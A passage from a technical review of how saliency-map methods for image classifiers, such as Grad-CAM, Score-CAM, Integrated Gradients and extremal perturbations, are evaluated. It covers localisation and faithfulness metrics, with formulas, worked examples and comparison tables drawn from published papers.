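| RISE | 86.9 / 75.1 | 50.8 / 45.3 | 86.4 / 78.8 | 54.7 / 50.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 / 74.0 | 54.2 / 49.0 | 90.4 / 82.3 | 57.3 / 52.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 / 76.1 | 51.5 / 45.9 | 88.9 / 78.7 | 56.5 / 51.5 |

Extremal perturbations scored highest only on VOC with VGG16, at 88.0%, compared with 86.9% for RISE and 86.6% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM, which needs a single backward pass, scored higher than they did in the other three columns, on both the full sets and the difficult subsets. Fong and colleagues fairly describe their method as "competitive". The table doesn't include Integrated Gradients or Score-CAM, which was published too late.

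A method's score can also depend heavily on the layer it takes its map from. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) ran the same test on VOC at many layers. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did worse at most layers than always pointing at the image's centre, and worked well only at the last convolutional layer. They attribute this to Grad-CAM averaging gradients over the whole map, which gives every location the same channel weights. If the channels respond to dogs and cats alike, as they often do in earlier layers, the heatmap can't separate the two.

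The plain gradient scores much higher when it is taken at a well-chosen layer. Fong and colleagues report 76.3% for it on VOC with VGG16. Rebuffi and colleagues got 86.6%, the same score as Grad-CAM, by taking the gradient at the last convolutional layer. They also multiplied gradients by activations cell by cell and combined the maps from several layers, which reached 91.2% with ResNet-50, above every score in that column of the table. These are the best results among several layers or weighting schemes, so they are somewhat optimistic. Even so, the choice of layer changed the plain gradient's score by more than the leading methods differ from one another.

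### How much of the map lies on the object

The pointing game ignores everything except one point. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the share of the map's total value that falls inside the object's box, and called this the energy-based pointing game. In the notation of Sattarzadeh and colleagues, S is the map and G is 1 inside the object and 0 outside it:

EBPG = Σ |S(u)| · G(u) / Σ |S(u)|, with both sums running over all pixels u.

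A uniform map has an EBPG equal to the share of the image that the object's box covers, and a map of random values scores about the same. If the box fills 45% of the photograph, a uniform map therefore scores 45%, even though it gives no information about where the object is.

Wang and colleagues ran this test with VGG16 on 500 randomly selected ImageNet validation photographs. Each had only one box for the target class, and the object filled at most half the image. "Mask" in the table is Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method, the predecessor of extremal perturbations, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights gradients differently.

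| Method | EBPG (%) |
|---|---|
| RISE | 36.3 |
| Plain gradient | 41.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 42.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 44.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 49.3 |
| Mask | 56.1 |
| Score-CAM | 63.7 |

Score-CAM's lead of 15.6 percentage points over Grad-CAM is too large to be explained by sampling error. EBPG lies between 0 and 100%, so the standard error of an average over 500 photographs can't exceed 2.2 points. But the lead may not hold on other datasets, since Sattarzadeh and colleagues found that Grad-CAM scored higher than Score-CAM on VOC.

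The 44.7% is harder to judge because Wang and colleagues don't give the average size of the boxes. For a rough guide, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) used ImageNet photographs whose boxes covered less than 33% of the image in *Restricting the Flow*, and their results imply an average of 16.7%. Wang and colleagues allowed boxes of up to 50%, so their average was probably higher. The 44.7% for Integrated Gradients may therefore be well above chance or only moderately above it.

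A more serious weakness of EBPG is that it depends on the map's lowest values. Suppose an object fills 20% of an image, and a map has a value of 1 on the object and 0.25 everywhere else. The object contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the background 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so the EBPG is 50%. Subtracting 0.25 from every pixel reduces the background to zero and raises the EBPG to 100%. Squaring the original map instead gives 80%. All three versions rank the pixels in the same order, and they look identical once the software stretches each map to fill the colour scale.

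This affects the methods unequally. Grad-CAM's ReLU sets many cells to zero, which amounts to a low floor. Score-CAM's softmax across channels gives every activation map a positive weight, so its background is less likely to reach zero unless the software subtracts the minimum at the end. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they did this when they describe the test. Integrated Gradients has a different problem because its values can be negative, and the formula above uses their absolute values. Strong evidence against a class therefore raises the score if it lies on the object. Setting negative values to zero first can give a different result.

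A few extreme values can also dominate the sum. Suppose a map is flat except for one pixel on the object, whose value equals the sum of all the others. If the object fills 20% of the image, the EBPG is about 60%. Schulz and colleagues tried a metric of this kind and rejected it because a few extreme pixels gave plain gradient maps the best score on ResNet-50.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues correct EBPG for object size by dividing it by the object's share of the image. A uniform map has a value of 1 on the resulting measure, which they call *lift*. On their brain scans, Grad-CAM's median EBPG was only 3.4%, but its lift was 1.65 because the tumours were tiny. On VOC photographs its lift was 1.53. Lift gives objects of all sizes the same chance level, but the maximum still depends on size. An object that fills half the image can have a lift of at most 2, while one that fills 2% can reach 50.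 Although Grad-CAM's two lifts are close, 1.53 may therefore be much nearer to the maximum for VOC's large objects than 1.65 is to the maximum for small tumours.

### Counting the highest-ranked pixels

Two other metrics use only the ranking of the pixels by value, so subtracting a floor or squaring a positive map doesn't change them. The first is mIoU. Sattarzadeh and colleagues compute it by selecting the top 20% of a map's pixels and comparing them with the object. The *intersection over union* is the area shared by the selection and the object, divided by the total area they cover together. The mIoU is the average of this ratio over all images.

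Because the selection always covers 20% of the image, a perfect score is impossible for most objects. If an object fills 5% of the image, the best selection covers all of it and another 15% of the image that is background, which gives 5/20, or 25%. If an object fills half of the image, the selection can cover only two fifths of it, so the maximum score is 40%. For an object that fills a share p of the image, random selection gives 0.2p / (0.2 + 0.8p) on average, or about 11% when p is 20%.

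The *Bbox score*, from Schulz and colleagues, is the share of a map's top N pixels that fall inside the object's box or outline, where N is the number of pixels the box or outline contains. A perfect map scores 100% whatever the object's size, and a random map scores, on average, the object's share of the image. Because the top N pixels and the object cover equal areas, a Bbox score of b corresponds to an intersection over union of b / (2 − b). For example, a Bbox score of 50% corresponds to an intersection over union of 33%.

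The table shows the average score for a map of random values, with the highest possible score in brackets where it is below 100%. The pointing game is scored without a margin here.

| Object's share of the image | Pointing game | EBPG | mIoU, top 20% | Bbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 4% (25%) | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 17% (40%) | 50% |

A uniform map gets the same EBPG as a random one, but all its pixels have the same value, so its mIoU and Bbox score depend on how the software breaks ties.

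Schulz and colleagues computed Bbox scores on 11,849 ImageNet photographs. Integrated Gradients scored 0.372 with ResNet-50 and 0.396 with VGG16, compared with 0.167 for random values. Grad-CAM scored clearly higher than Integrated Gradients with ResNet-50 (0.465), but almost the same with VGG16 (0.399). Plain gradient maps, which scored best when the metric summed the values inside the box, scored 0.259 with ResNet-50, the lowest result apart from random values.

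EBPG and the Bbox score can rank two methods in opposite orders. In Sattarzadeh and colleagues' test on VOC with VGG16, RISE had a much lower EBPG than Grad-CAM (33.4% against 55.4%) but a higher Bbox score (54.6% against 51.7%). RISE's map averages masks that keep pixels all over the image, so even irrelevant pixels get a substantial value. This lowers its EBPG, even though RISE often gives the right pixels the highest values.

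Metrics based on overlap give higher scores to maps that cover the whole object, while the pointing game doesn't. Zhang and colleagues saw this difference when they compared two of their own methods. With GoogLeNet on VOC, contrastive excitation backprop scored 85.1% in the pointing game, and the ordinary version scored 79.3%. They then drew the tightest box around the bright part of each map on ImageNet, and counted an error if its intersection over union with the true box was below 0.5. The error rate was 57.0% for the contrastive version and 38.7% for the ordinary one. The contrastive maps usually highlight just the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for the pointing game but not for drawing a box around the whole object.

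In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) object to overlap metrics because a classifier may need only part of an object, and a correct map would then leave the rest dark. The Bbox score has a milder version of the same problem, since it is computed over as many pixels as the object contains even if the network used only a tenth of them. The paper's *relevance mass accuracy* and *relevance rank accuracy* are essentially the same measures as EBPG and the Bbox score, respectively.

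### What if the network uses the background?

All of these metrics assume that the evidence for a class lies on the object. If the network used the leaf in Sundararajan and colleagues' butterfly photograph, Integrated Gradients correctly highlighted it, but the map would still score lower on every metric in this section that uses more than the map's highest point.

This probably happens often. Arras and colleagues cite earlier findings that classifiers can miss a cow on a beach and can see "a herd of sheep" in an empty green landscape. Zhang and colleagues found that a network's map for "father" mostly highlighted the child in the photograph. They reasonably took this as a clue to what the network had learned about fathers, but the pointing game would count it as a miss. Elsewhere in the same paper, they treat similar cases as failures, such as when the map for "sink" pointed to the tap and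 the map for "skis" pointed to the poles. These things usually appear together in photographs, so the network may well have relied on the tap and the poles.

In Akter and colleagues' experiment on brain scans, the normally trained network classified about 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the highest point of its Grad-CAM heatmap fell on the tumour in only 7% of cases, and only 3% of the heat lay on it. Earlier work had shown that a tumour's type in this dataset can be guessed from parts of the scan outside the tumour, partly because different types appear in different anatomy. As with the gliomas in Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' study, we can't tell from the localisation scores whether the heatmaps are poor or the network is using the tumour's surroundings.

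The usual reply is that localisation still tests whether a map distinguishes between classes. If a photograph shows a dog on the left and a bicycle on the right, the maps for "dog" and "bicycle" should peak in different places. If a method produces the same map for both classes, its peak can fall on at most one of the two objects. The classifier's use of background can explain a dog map that highlights the grass, but it is a less likely explanation for one that peaks on the bicycle.

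This is a good argument for using the difficult subset, where every photograph includes a second class. Subtracting the map for "not this class" should help most on these photographs, and it did. With GoogLeNet on VOC, it raised excitation backprop's score by 12 percentage points on the difficult subset and by 6 on all photographs.

The argument is weaker for networks trained on ImageNet. Arras and colleagues point out that these networks learn to give one label per photograph, and that most of their layers detect the same features whatever the class. It may therefore be unfair to expect very different maps for two classes. They consider that expectation more reasonable for networks trained to give several labels, as Zhang and colleagues' networks were for VOC and COCO. Wang and colleagues' EBPG test used an ImageNet network and didn't require a second object in the photograph, so the reply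 offers it little support. The test mostly measures whether the map separates the object from its background, and the objection about context applies to that measurement.

Even a good score on the difficult subset doesn't prove that a method distinguishes well between classes. A map that highlights whatever stands out in a photograph can do fairly well in the pointing game, even if it hardly depends on the class. Rebuffi and colleagues compared VGG16's maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring class on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For ordinary excitation backprop, the two maps had a correlation close to 1, although the lowest-scoring class wasn't in the photograph at all. In Fong and colleagues' test, the same method scored 56.6% on the difficult subset with a version of VGG16 adapted to VOC, 14 points better than pointing at the centre.

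## How is faithfulness to the network measured?

Faithfulness tests alter the photograph according to the map instead of comparing the map with a box or an outline. Most papers use some combination of average drop, average increase, insertion and deletion. These tests normally use the class probability as the score, not the logit.

### Average drop and average increase

Both of these measures show the network only what the map highlights. The test rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the photograph by it, pixel by pixel. Let Y be the class probability for the original photograph and O the probability for the masked one. For N photographs,

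average drop = (100 / N) · Σ max(0, Y − O) / Y

average increase = (100 / N) · (number of photographs where O is greater than Y).

A good map should have a low average drop and a high average increase. Suppose the probability goes from 0.8 to 0.6 for one photograph and from 0.5 to 0.7 for another. The first probability falls by a quarter and the second counts as a drop of zero, so the average drop is 12.5%. The probability rises for one of the two photographs, so the average increase is 50%.

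The drop is relative, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.45. Average increase ignores size, so a rise from 0.500 to 0.501 counts the same as a rise to 0.9. Papers also print different formulas for the drop. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) leaves out the division by Y, which turns the 12.5% above into 10 percentage points. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) divides by O instead, perhaps by mistake, which would give 16.7%.

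Wang and colleagues ran both tests with VGG16 on 2,000 random ImageNet validation photographs. They also hid half of each photograph's pixels completely, so no map could score well just by leaving everything visible. "Mask" is again Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method.

| Method | Average drop (%) | Average increase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 63.5 | 5.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 47.8 | 19.6 |
| RISE | 47.0 | 14.0 |
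| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5 | 18.9 |
| Score-CAM | 31.5 | 30.6 |

Score-CAM won both tests easily. Wang and colleagues conclude that it reveals the network's decisions more faithfully than "previous approaches", but they left gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, out of this test because of their "different visual properties". That is reasonable, since multiplying a photograph by a speckled map leaves only specks, but it means the table doesn't show whether Score-CAM is more faithful than Integrated Gradients. Khadka and colleagues likewise compared DD-CAM only with other CAM methods, because they consider such metrics "not directly compatible" with methods that score parts of the input directly.

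### Insertion and deletion

Deletion removes the photograph's pixels in order, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracks the class probability along the way. The result is the area under this curve, with the share of removed pixels on the horizontal axis. If the map has found the important pixels, the probability falls quickly and the area is small. For a curve of 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 at equal steps, the area is

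(1/3) · [(0.8 + 0.3)/2 + (0.3 + 0.1)/2 + (0.1 + 0)/2] = 0.27.

Insertion starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and adds the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area under the curve is better. A curve with values of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 has an area of 0.53.

Both measures use only the map's ranking of the pixels, while average drop also depends on the map's values. The areas also depend on the network's confidence. If a less confident network gives half the probability at every step, both areas are halved, even though the map is no better or worse.

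In their second experiment, again with 2,000 photographs, Wang and colleagues removed or added 1% of the pixels at a time. Score-CAM had an insertion area of 0.386 and a deletion area of 0.077, compared with 0.357 and 0.089 for Grad-CAM and 0.346 and 0.082 for Grad-CAM++. Score-CAM again did best, but by a much smaller margin than on average drop. The table didn't include Integrated Gradients or any mask search.

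Two later papers repeated these measurements with VGG16 on ImageNet validation photographs. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) used all 50,000 photographs. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) ran the tests to evaluate the new method it introduced. Each cell below gives Grad-CAM's score first and Score-CAM's second.

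| Source | Average drop (%) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 47.8 / 31.5 | 0.357 / 0.386 | 0.089 / 0.077 |
| Poppi and colleagues | 66.4 / 26.1 | 0.196 / 0.470 | 0.111 / 0.095 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14.2 / 13.5 | 0.641 / 0.625 | 0.116 / 0.121 |

Grad-CAM's average drop ranges from 14.2% to 66.4% across the rows, although the method, network and dataset are nominally the same. Score-CAM beats Grad-CAM on that measure by 40 points in one paper and by less than one point in another. In the Opti-CAM paper, Grad-CAM scores slightly better than Score-CAM on both insertion and deletion.

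Wang and colleagues hid half the pixels, which probably explains some of the difference in average drop. Other possible causes are the rescaling of the map, the starting image for insertion, and whether the map explains the predicted class or the labelled one. Whatever the cause, it's unsafe to compare faithfulness scores from different papers.

### Does the test suit the method?

Some methods work similarly to one of the tests, which may give them an advantage on that test. The discussion below is mostly argument, but it includes a few relevant experiments.

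Score-CAM has the closest match between how it builds a heatmap and how that heatmap is tested. It weights each activation map by the class score the network gives the photograph after the photograph is multiplied by that map. Average drop uses the class score after the photograph is multiplied by the finished heatmap. The two calculations aren't identical, because Score-CAM tests the maps one at a time and average drop tests their weighted sum. But Score-CAM gives more weight to features that score well when the rest of the photograph is dark, and average drop then tests the heatmap on a darkened photograph.

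Score-CAM's maps may also score well simply because they leave more of the photograph visible. In Poppi and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50, the average value of a Score-CAM map was 42% of the maximum, compared with 22% for Grad-CAM. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because with VGG16, Score-CAM's maps had a lower average value than Grad-CAM++'s (20% against 26%) and still had the lower average drop (26.1% against 32.9%).

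Opti-CAM, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, matches the average-drop test much more closely. It combines activation maps as Score-CAM does, but optimises the weights for each photograph to give the masked photograph the highest logit. With VGG16, its average drop was 1.3% and its average increase 92.7%, compared with 13.5% and 41.7% for Score-CAM. With ResNet-50, however, it did worse than Score-CAM on both insertion (0.620 against 0.657) and deletion (0.197 against 0.163). A method can therefore achieve an excellent average drop mostly by optimising for it, rather than by finding the evidence more accurately.

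Average drop puts extremal perturbations at a disadvantage. The method looks for a region that is sufficient for the classification when the rest of the image is blurred, but average drop replaces the rest with black or grey. A mask that keeps 10% of the photograph hides nearly everything else, while a Score-CAM heatmap only fades much of it. Insertion and deletion rank pixels by their values, but the mask is nearly binary, so the ranking inside the region depends on tiny differences between values close to 1.

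In the Opti-CAM paper, extremal perturbations had the worst average drop of any method on ResNet-50 (38.1%) but the best insertion area (0.707). These scores are consistent with average drop being a poor fit for the method, but they don't prove that the replacement colour is responsible. A direct test would score the same masks twice, once with blur and once with black.

The pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks highest are scattered. Deleting them leaves a photograph full of small black dots, unlike anything in the training data. The class score may fall because of the dots, whether or not the deleted pixels mattered. Insertion should have the opposite bias, since isolated pixels on a black background don't look like an object even if they all come from the dog.

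Results from Nieradzik and colleagues support this. They tested 14 attribution methods and two controls that don't use the network: random values and an edge detector. They ran the tests on three datasets (ImageNet, pet photographs and chest X-rays) with five CNNs for each, and averaged the scores over the 15 combinations.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion from black | Insertion from blur |
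|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.528 |
| Edge detector | 0.332 | 0.401 | 0.564 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.295 | 0.532 | 0.712 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.310 | 0.694 | 0.786 |
| Score-CAM | 0.337 | 0.661 | 0.764 |

Random values did better on deletion than either Grad-CAM or Score-CAM, and almost as well as Integrated Gradients. A random map contains no information about the network, so it presumably scores well because scattered holes damage the photograph. Integrated Gradients beats Score-CAM on deletion but does worse on both kinds of insertion, as we would expect from the argument. The scores vary widely between datasets and networks. The standard deviation of Integrated Gradients' deletion score is 0.319, larger than the average score.

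Integrated Gradients scores far higher than the random map on insertion from black, 0.532 against 0.302, even though the test probably puts it at a disadvantage. The random map also scores 0.302 on deletion, because deleting pixels in random order is the same as inserting them in random order and reading the curve backwards.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, also found that the sparse maps of gradient-based methods usually score better than other maps on faithfulness metrics. They recommend using these metrics only to compare methods that produce similar maps, such as two CAM methods. That would rule out most direct comparisons between extremal perturbations, Score-CAM and Integrated Gradients.

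### Maps that score well without explaining anything

A map that doesn't explain the classifier's prediction can still get a good average drop, as Poppi and colleagues showed with a map they call Fake-CAM. It has a value of 1 everywhere except in the top left corner, where it is 0. Multiplying a photograph by this map changes almost nothing, so the class score hardly changes. With VGG16, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15% and an average increase of 45.5%, compared with 26.1% and 24.8% for Score-CAM, the best real method in the test.

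The average increase is so high because any tiny change to the photograph raises the probability about as often as it lowers it, and the measure counts every rise. Fake-CAM did badly on insertion and deletion because those tests depend on how a map ranks the pixels, and Fake-CAM's map doesn't rank them. Its area was 0.357 for insertion and 0.329 for deletion, compared with 0.470 and 0.095 for Score-CAM.

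To rule out such maps, Poppi and colleagues combine average drop with two other measures. *Complexity* is essentially the map's average value, so it is high for maps that highlight everything. *Coherency* is the correlation between the original map and the map that the same method produces for the masked photograph, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The combined score, ADCC, is their harmonic mean:

ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop)].

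For Score-CAM on VGG16, the three terms are 0.938, 0.797 and 0.739, and ADCC is 0.817. Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, so its ADCC is almost 0. ADCC also changes the ranking of real methods. On ResNeXt-50, a later relative of ResNet-50, Score-CAM has the lowest average drop, but Grad-CAM has a slightly higher ADCC (0.761 against 0.754) because it highlights less of the photograph.

ADCC doesn't completely solve the problem. Domeniconi and colleagues built a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Applying it halves the photograph's contrast, which many networks tolerate well. The map's complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is 1 because the map never changes. If the average drop is 10%, its ADCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73, not far below the 0.78 that Poppi and colleagues report for Score-CAM on ResNet-50. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, this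 map did about as well as real methods on both average drop and ADCC.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different repair, *average gain*, which DEEL's *Average Gain*, a software documentation page, describes as a complement to average drop. It measures how much the probability rises, as a share of the largest possible rise:

average gain = (100 / N) · Σ max(0, O − Y) / (1 − Y).

In the two-photograph example, the rise from 0.5 to 0.7 is 40% of the possible rise and the other photograph contributes zero, so the average gain is 20%. Fake-CAM's tiny rises now count for little, and its average gain with VGG16 was 0.6%, compared with 15.6% for Score-CAM and 71.2% for Opti-CAM.

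Average gain exposes Fake-CAM, but it gives Opti-CAM the same kind of advantage as before, since Opti-CAM searches for the mask that raises the score most. It's also not obvious that a faithful map should raise the score. If a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 because there is a cat beside the dog, hiding the cat may raise the probability to 0.9. A map that hides the cat shows the evidence for "dog" but not why the network was unsure.

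Zhang and colleagues also used the true object box as a map. The average drop in VGG16's score was 67.2% when it was given only the contents of the box, and 44.0% when it was given everything except the box. They take this as evidence that a network's decision depends on context as well as the object, and that good localisation and good interpretability don't always go together.

The network's use of context may be part of the reason, but area probably matters too. A nearly uniform map had an energy-based pointing game score of 28.5% on VGG16, which suggests that the boxes covered less than a third of the average photograph. If so, the version without the object kept more than twice as many pixels.

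### Making the altered photographs less strange

All these tests can produce images unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this as a reason for relying on axioms when they introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017.

One simple precaution is to remove fewer pixels. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) stop after deleting 15% of the pixels, because the images become less realistic as more are removed. This reduces the problem but leaves most of the ranking untested, and deleting 15% of the pixels in scattered places can still make an image very unrealistic.

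Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough solution in 2018, called ROAR (Remove and Retrain). It replaces the highest-ranked pixels in the photographs with the dataset's average colour and retrains the network on the altered photographs. Because the retrained network has been trained on photographs with such gaps, their unfamiliarity should no longer lower its accuracy. If its accuracy is still low, the removed pixels must have contained useful information.

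Gevaert and colleagues object that an attribution map is supposed to show what the original network relied on, but the network retrained for ROAR can learn to use something else. Suppose a network recognises dogs only by their heads, and a perfect map highlights the heads. After retraining on images without the heads, the new network may recognise dogs by their bodies and lose no accuracy, so the perfect map gets a poor score. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If the removed pixels follow each dog's outline, a network can learn to recognise the dog-shaped hole.

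ROAD (Remove and Debias), which Yao Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids retraining by filling the gaps more realistically. As Domeniconi and colleagues describe it, ROAD blends the removed pixels into their surroundings and adds some noise. It removes pixels in two orders, least important first and most important first, and subtracts one probability from the other:

ROAD = average of [P(least important removed) − P(most important removed)], for 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels.

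Suppose the probabilities are 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 when the least important pixels are removed first, and 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 when the most important are removed first. The differences are 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and ROAD is their mean, 0.375. For a random map, both orders lower the probability by the same amount on average, so ROAD is close to zero. This fixes the problem in the table above, where a random map could score better than Grad-CAM.

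ROAD gave low scores to all of Domeniconi and colleagues' trivial maps, but it depends only on the ranking of the pixels. When they raised a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of one eighth, which makes nearly the whole map bright, ROAD stayed at 0.71. They therefore replaced average drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula and called the result ARCC. Flattening the same map lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63. On artificial images where they knew which pixels mattered, ARCC agreed best with the right answer and average drop agreed least. The printed formula doesn't account for ROAD being zero or negative, in which case a harmonic mean makes no sense.

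Other researchers decided against ROAD after testing it on satellite images and photographs of food (*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*). They measured how far the network's accuracy fell as pixels were removed. On the food photographs, layer-wise relevance propagation ranked best of eight methods when the most important pixels were removed first, but worst when the least important were removed first. For Integrated Gradients and several other methods, accuracy fell faster when the *least* important pixels were removed first, the reverse of what should happen. ROAD's running time also rose steeply as more pixels were removed.

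The result for Integrated Gradients could mean that its maps were poor, that the filling still damaged the images, or that the paper ranked the pixels by signed values. In a signed map, the lowest-ranked pixels have strongly negative attributions, and the network may be very sensitive to them. The pixels that don't matter are in the middle of the ranking.

Nieradzik and colleagues' test alters pixels instead of removing them. It first moves every colour value in the photograph up or down by 1, on a scale from 0 to 255, whichever makes the network's answer worse. This *adversarial perturbation* is invisible to people but can change the predicted class. The test then restores the original pixels in the order given by the map and measures the area under the probability curve. If the map is good, the class should return quickly.

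The images stay close to real photographs throughout. Restoring more of the photograph should never lower the score, and in the new test the score held or rose in 96.7% of steps, compared with 67.1% for insertion from black. The new test also ranked the random map last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations of dataset and network, while deletion ranked the random map last in only two.

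The new test, however, favours methods that rank pixels by the size of their gradients. The perturbation follows the sign of the gradient, and for such a small change, restoring a pixel value raises the score roughly in proportion to the size of its gradient. Ranking pixels by gradient size should therefore be close to the best strategy. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient came first and second, with 0.562 and 0.544, ahead of Score-CAM (0.492) and Integrated Gradients (0.488). On insertion, the plain gradient was the worst of the 14 real methods from either starting image. The results show only that SmoothGrad best identifies the pixels where tiny changes matter, which can leave out saturated features. They are not enough to support the conclusion of Nieradzik and colleagues that SmoothGrad is the best method available.

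### How far do the metrics agree?

If these metrics all measure faithfulness, they should rank methods in roughly the same order. Researchers usually check this with *Kendall's τ*, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if every pair of methods is in the same order in both rankings, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 if half the pairs agree. A τ of 0.2 means 60% of the pairs agree.

Stassin and colleagues compared 14 metrics, including six for faithfulness, on nine explanation methods that included Score-CAM and Integrated Gradients. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG16, and 2,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset with ResNet-50. No two faithfulness metrics were significantly correlated in all three settings.

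Even a single metric could give different rankings depending on what replaced the removed pixels. Stassin and colleagues filled them with black, white or one of two kinds of random colour. With pixel-by-pixel deletion, some pairs of fillings gave rankings with a τ below 0.2. A version that removes patches of 14 × 14 pixels was much more stable, with τ above 0.85 for every pair of fillings. This fits the idea that scattered holes are a large part of the problem, although the two metrics may also differ in other ways.

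They also included three controls: random values, an edge detector and a bright blob in the middle of the image. No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three near the bottom. The metrics clearly failed on random values, which did well on both kinds of deletion with ResNet-50. It is less clear that they failed on the blob, because it can cover the right pixels when the object is in the middle.

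According to Gevaert and colleagues, Richard Tomsett and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that scores depend heavily on details such as whether the test replaces pixels with zeros or noise, and whether it removes the most or least important pixels first. Gevaert and colleagues extended the comparison to 13 metrics and eight datasets. They also found that different metrics seem to measure different properties, and that results for one dataset don't necessarily hold for another. They recommend testing several methods on the network and data at hand instead of relying on a general ranking.

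Nieradzik and colleagues measured this second kind of disagreement by comparing each metric's rankings across their 15 combinations of dataset and network. The average τ was 0.24 for deletion, 0.35 for insertion from black, 0.43 for insertion from blur and 0.47 for their own test. Even with the most consistent metric, about a quarter of the pairs of methods change order when the dataset or network changes. Some of these changes may reflect real differences, since a method can suit one network better than another, but deletion's τ of 0.24 is low for a test that people use to choose a general-purpose method.

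### What newer papers report

Recent papers tend to add metrics rather than replace old ones. *JAFAR* (2025), which presents a way to enlarge a network's internal feature maps, reports average drop, average increase, average gain, coherency and ADCC. Khadka and colleagues evaluate DD-CAM with six metrics, including how far the score falls when the highlighted region is hidden. Eshghi and colleagues call evaluation "a persistent source of disagreement" in CAM research, and their 2026 review lists ADCC and ROAD alongside average drop, insertion and deletion.

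Using several metrics helps when they have different weaknesses, but many of these metrics overlap. Average drop, average increase, average gain and ADCC all use the class score of the same masked photograph, so a misleading score affects all four.

Insertion and deletion remain the main test for methods that rank whole regions. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* divides each photograph into about 64 regions. Besides the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, it reports the score when half the regions are visible, the highest score anywhere on the insertion curve, and the number of forward passes. The number of passes is useful to report because these methods need so many. The standard *greedy* search, which tests every remaining region at each step and adds the one that improves the score most, takes about 4,100 passes per photograph.

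A greedy search comes close to optimising the insertion curve, so its high insertion score is partly a result of its design, as is Opti-CAM's score on average drop. The paper then refines the search by first looking for a good set of eight regions. On photographs that ResNet-101 classified correctly, this raised the insertion area from 0.841 to 0.848, but it also raised the deletion area from 0.130 to 0.142, which is worse. The search chose the first eight regions only by how well they preserved the class score when shown alone, not by how far the score fell without them.

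## How do the three methods compare on the same networks and images?

Test conditions strongly affect the scores, so the fairest way to compare the three methods is to run them on the same networks and photographs. Such comparisons are rare, but Sattarzadeh and colleagues published one in 2020, when they introduced SISE (Semantic Input Sampling for Explanation) and tested it against seven other methods, including extremal perturbations, Score-CAM and Integrated Gradients.

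SISE is closely related to Score-CAM. It takes activation maps from the end of every block of layers, keeps those with a positive average gradient for the class, and uses them as masks. It divides each mask's contribution by the mask's area to avoid favoring broad masks, then merges the results from the different blocks.

### What the SISE comparison measured

Sattarzadeh and colleagues used the VOC 2007 test set and the COCO 2014 validation set. Their VGG16 and ResNet-50 networks came from the TorchRay library and had been trained to assign several labels to one photograph. They made a separate map for every class that people had labelled, whether or not the network recognised it, so a photograph labelled with a dog and a cat got two maps.

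The accuracy figures imply about 1.5 labelled classes per photograph on VOC and 2.9 on COCO. The network's five highest-scoring classes included 93% of the labelled classes on VOC but only about 70% on COCO, so many COCO maps explain a class to which the network gave a low score.

The drop and increase tests kept the top 15% of each map's pixels and hid the rest. The same amount of the photograph was therefore visible for every method, so a broad map could not score better by revealing more of it.

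The table shows the VOC results for the three methods and Grad-CAM. Each cell gives VGG16 first and ResNet-50 second. Lower is better for drop and run time, and higher is better for the rest.

| VOC 2007 | Extremal perturbations | Score-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBPG (%) | 61.2 / 63.2 | 46.4 / 35.6 | 36.9 / 40.6 | 55.4 / 60.1 |
| mIoU (%) | 25.4 / 26.3 | 27.7 / 31.0 | 14.1 / 15.4 | 26.5 / 32.2 |
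| Bbox (%) | 51.2 / 52.3 | 55.0 / 60.0 | 34.0 / 34.8 | 51.7 / 60.3 |
| Drop (%) | 43.9 / 39.4 | 39.8 / 35.4 | 64.7 / 66.1 | 49.5 / 35.8 |
| Increase (%) | 32.7 / 34.3 | 36.4 / 37.1 | 26.2 / 24.2 | 31.1 / 36.6 |
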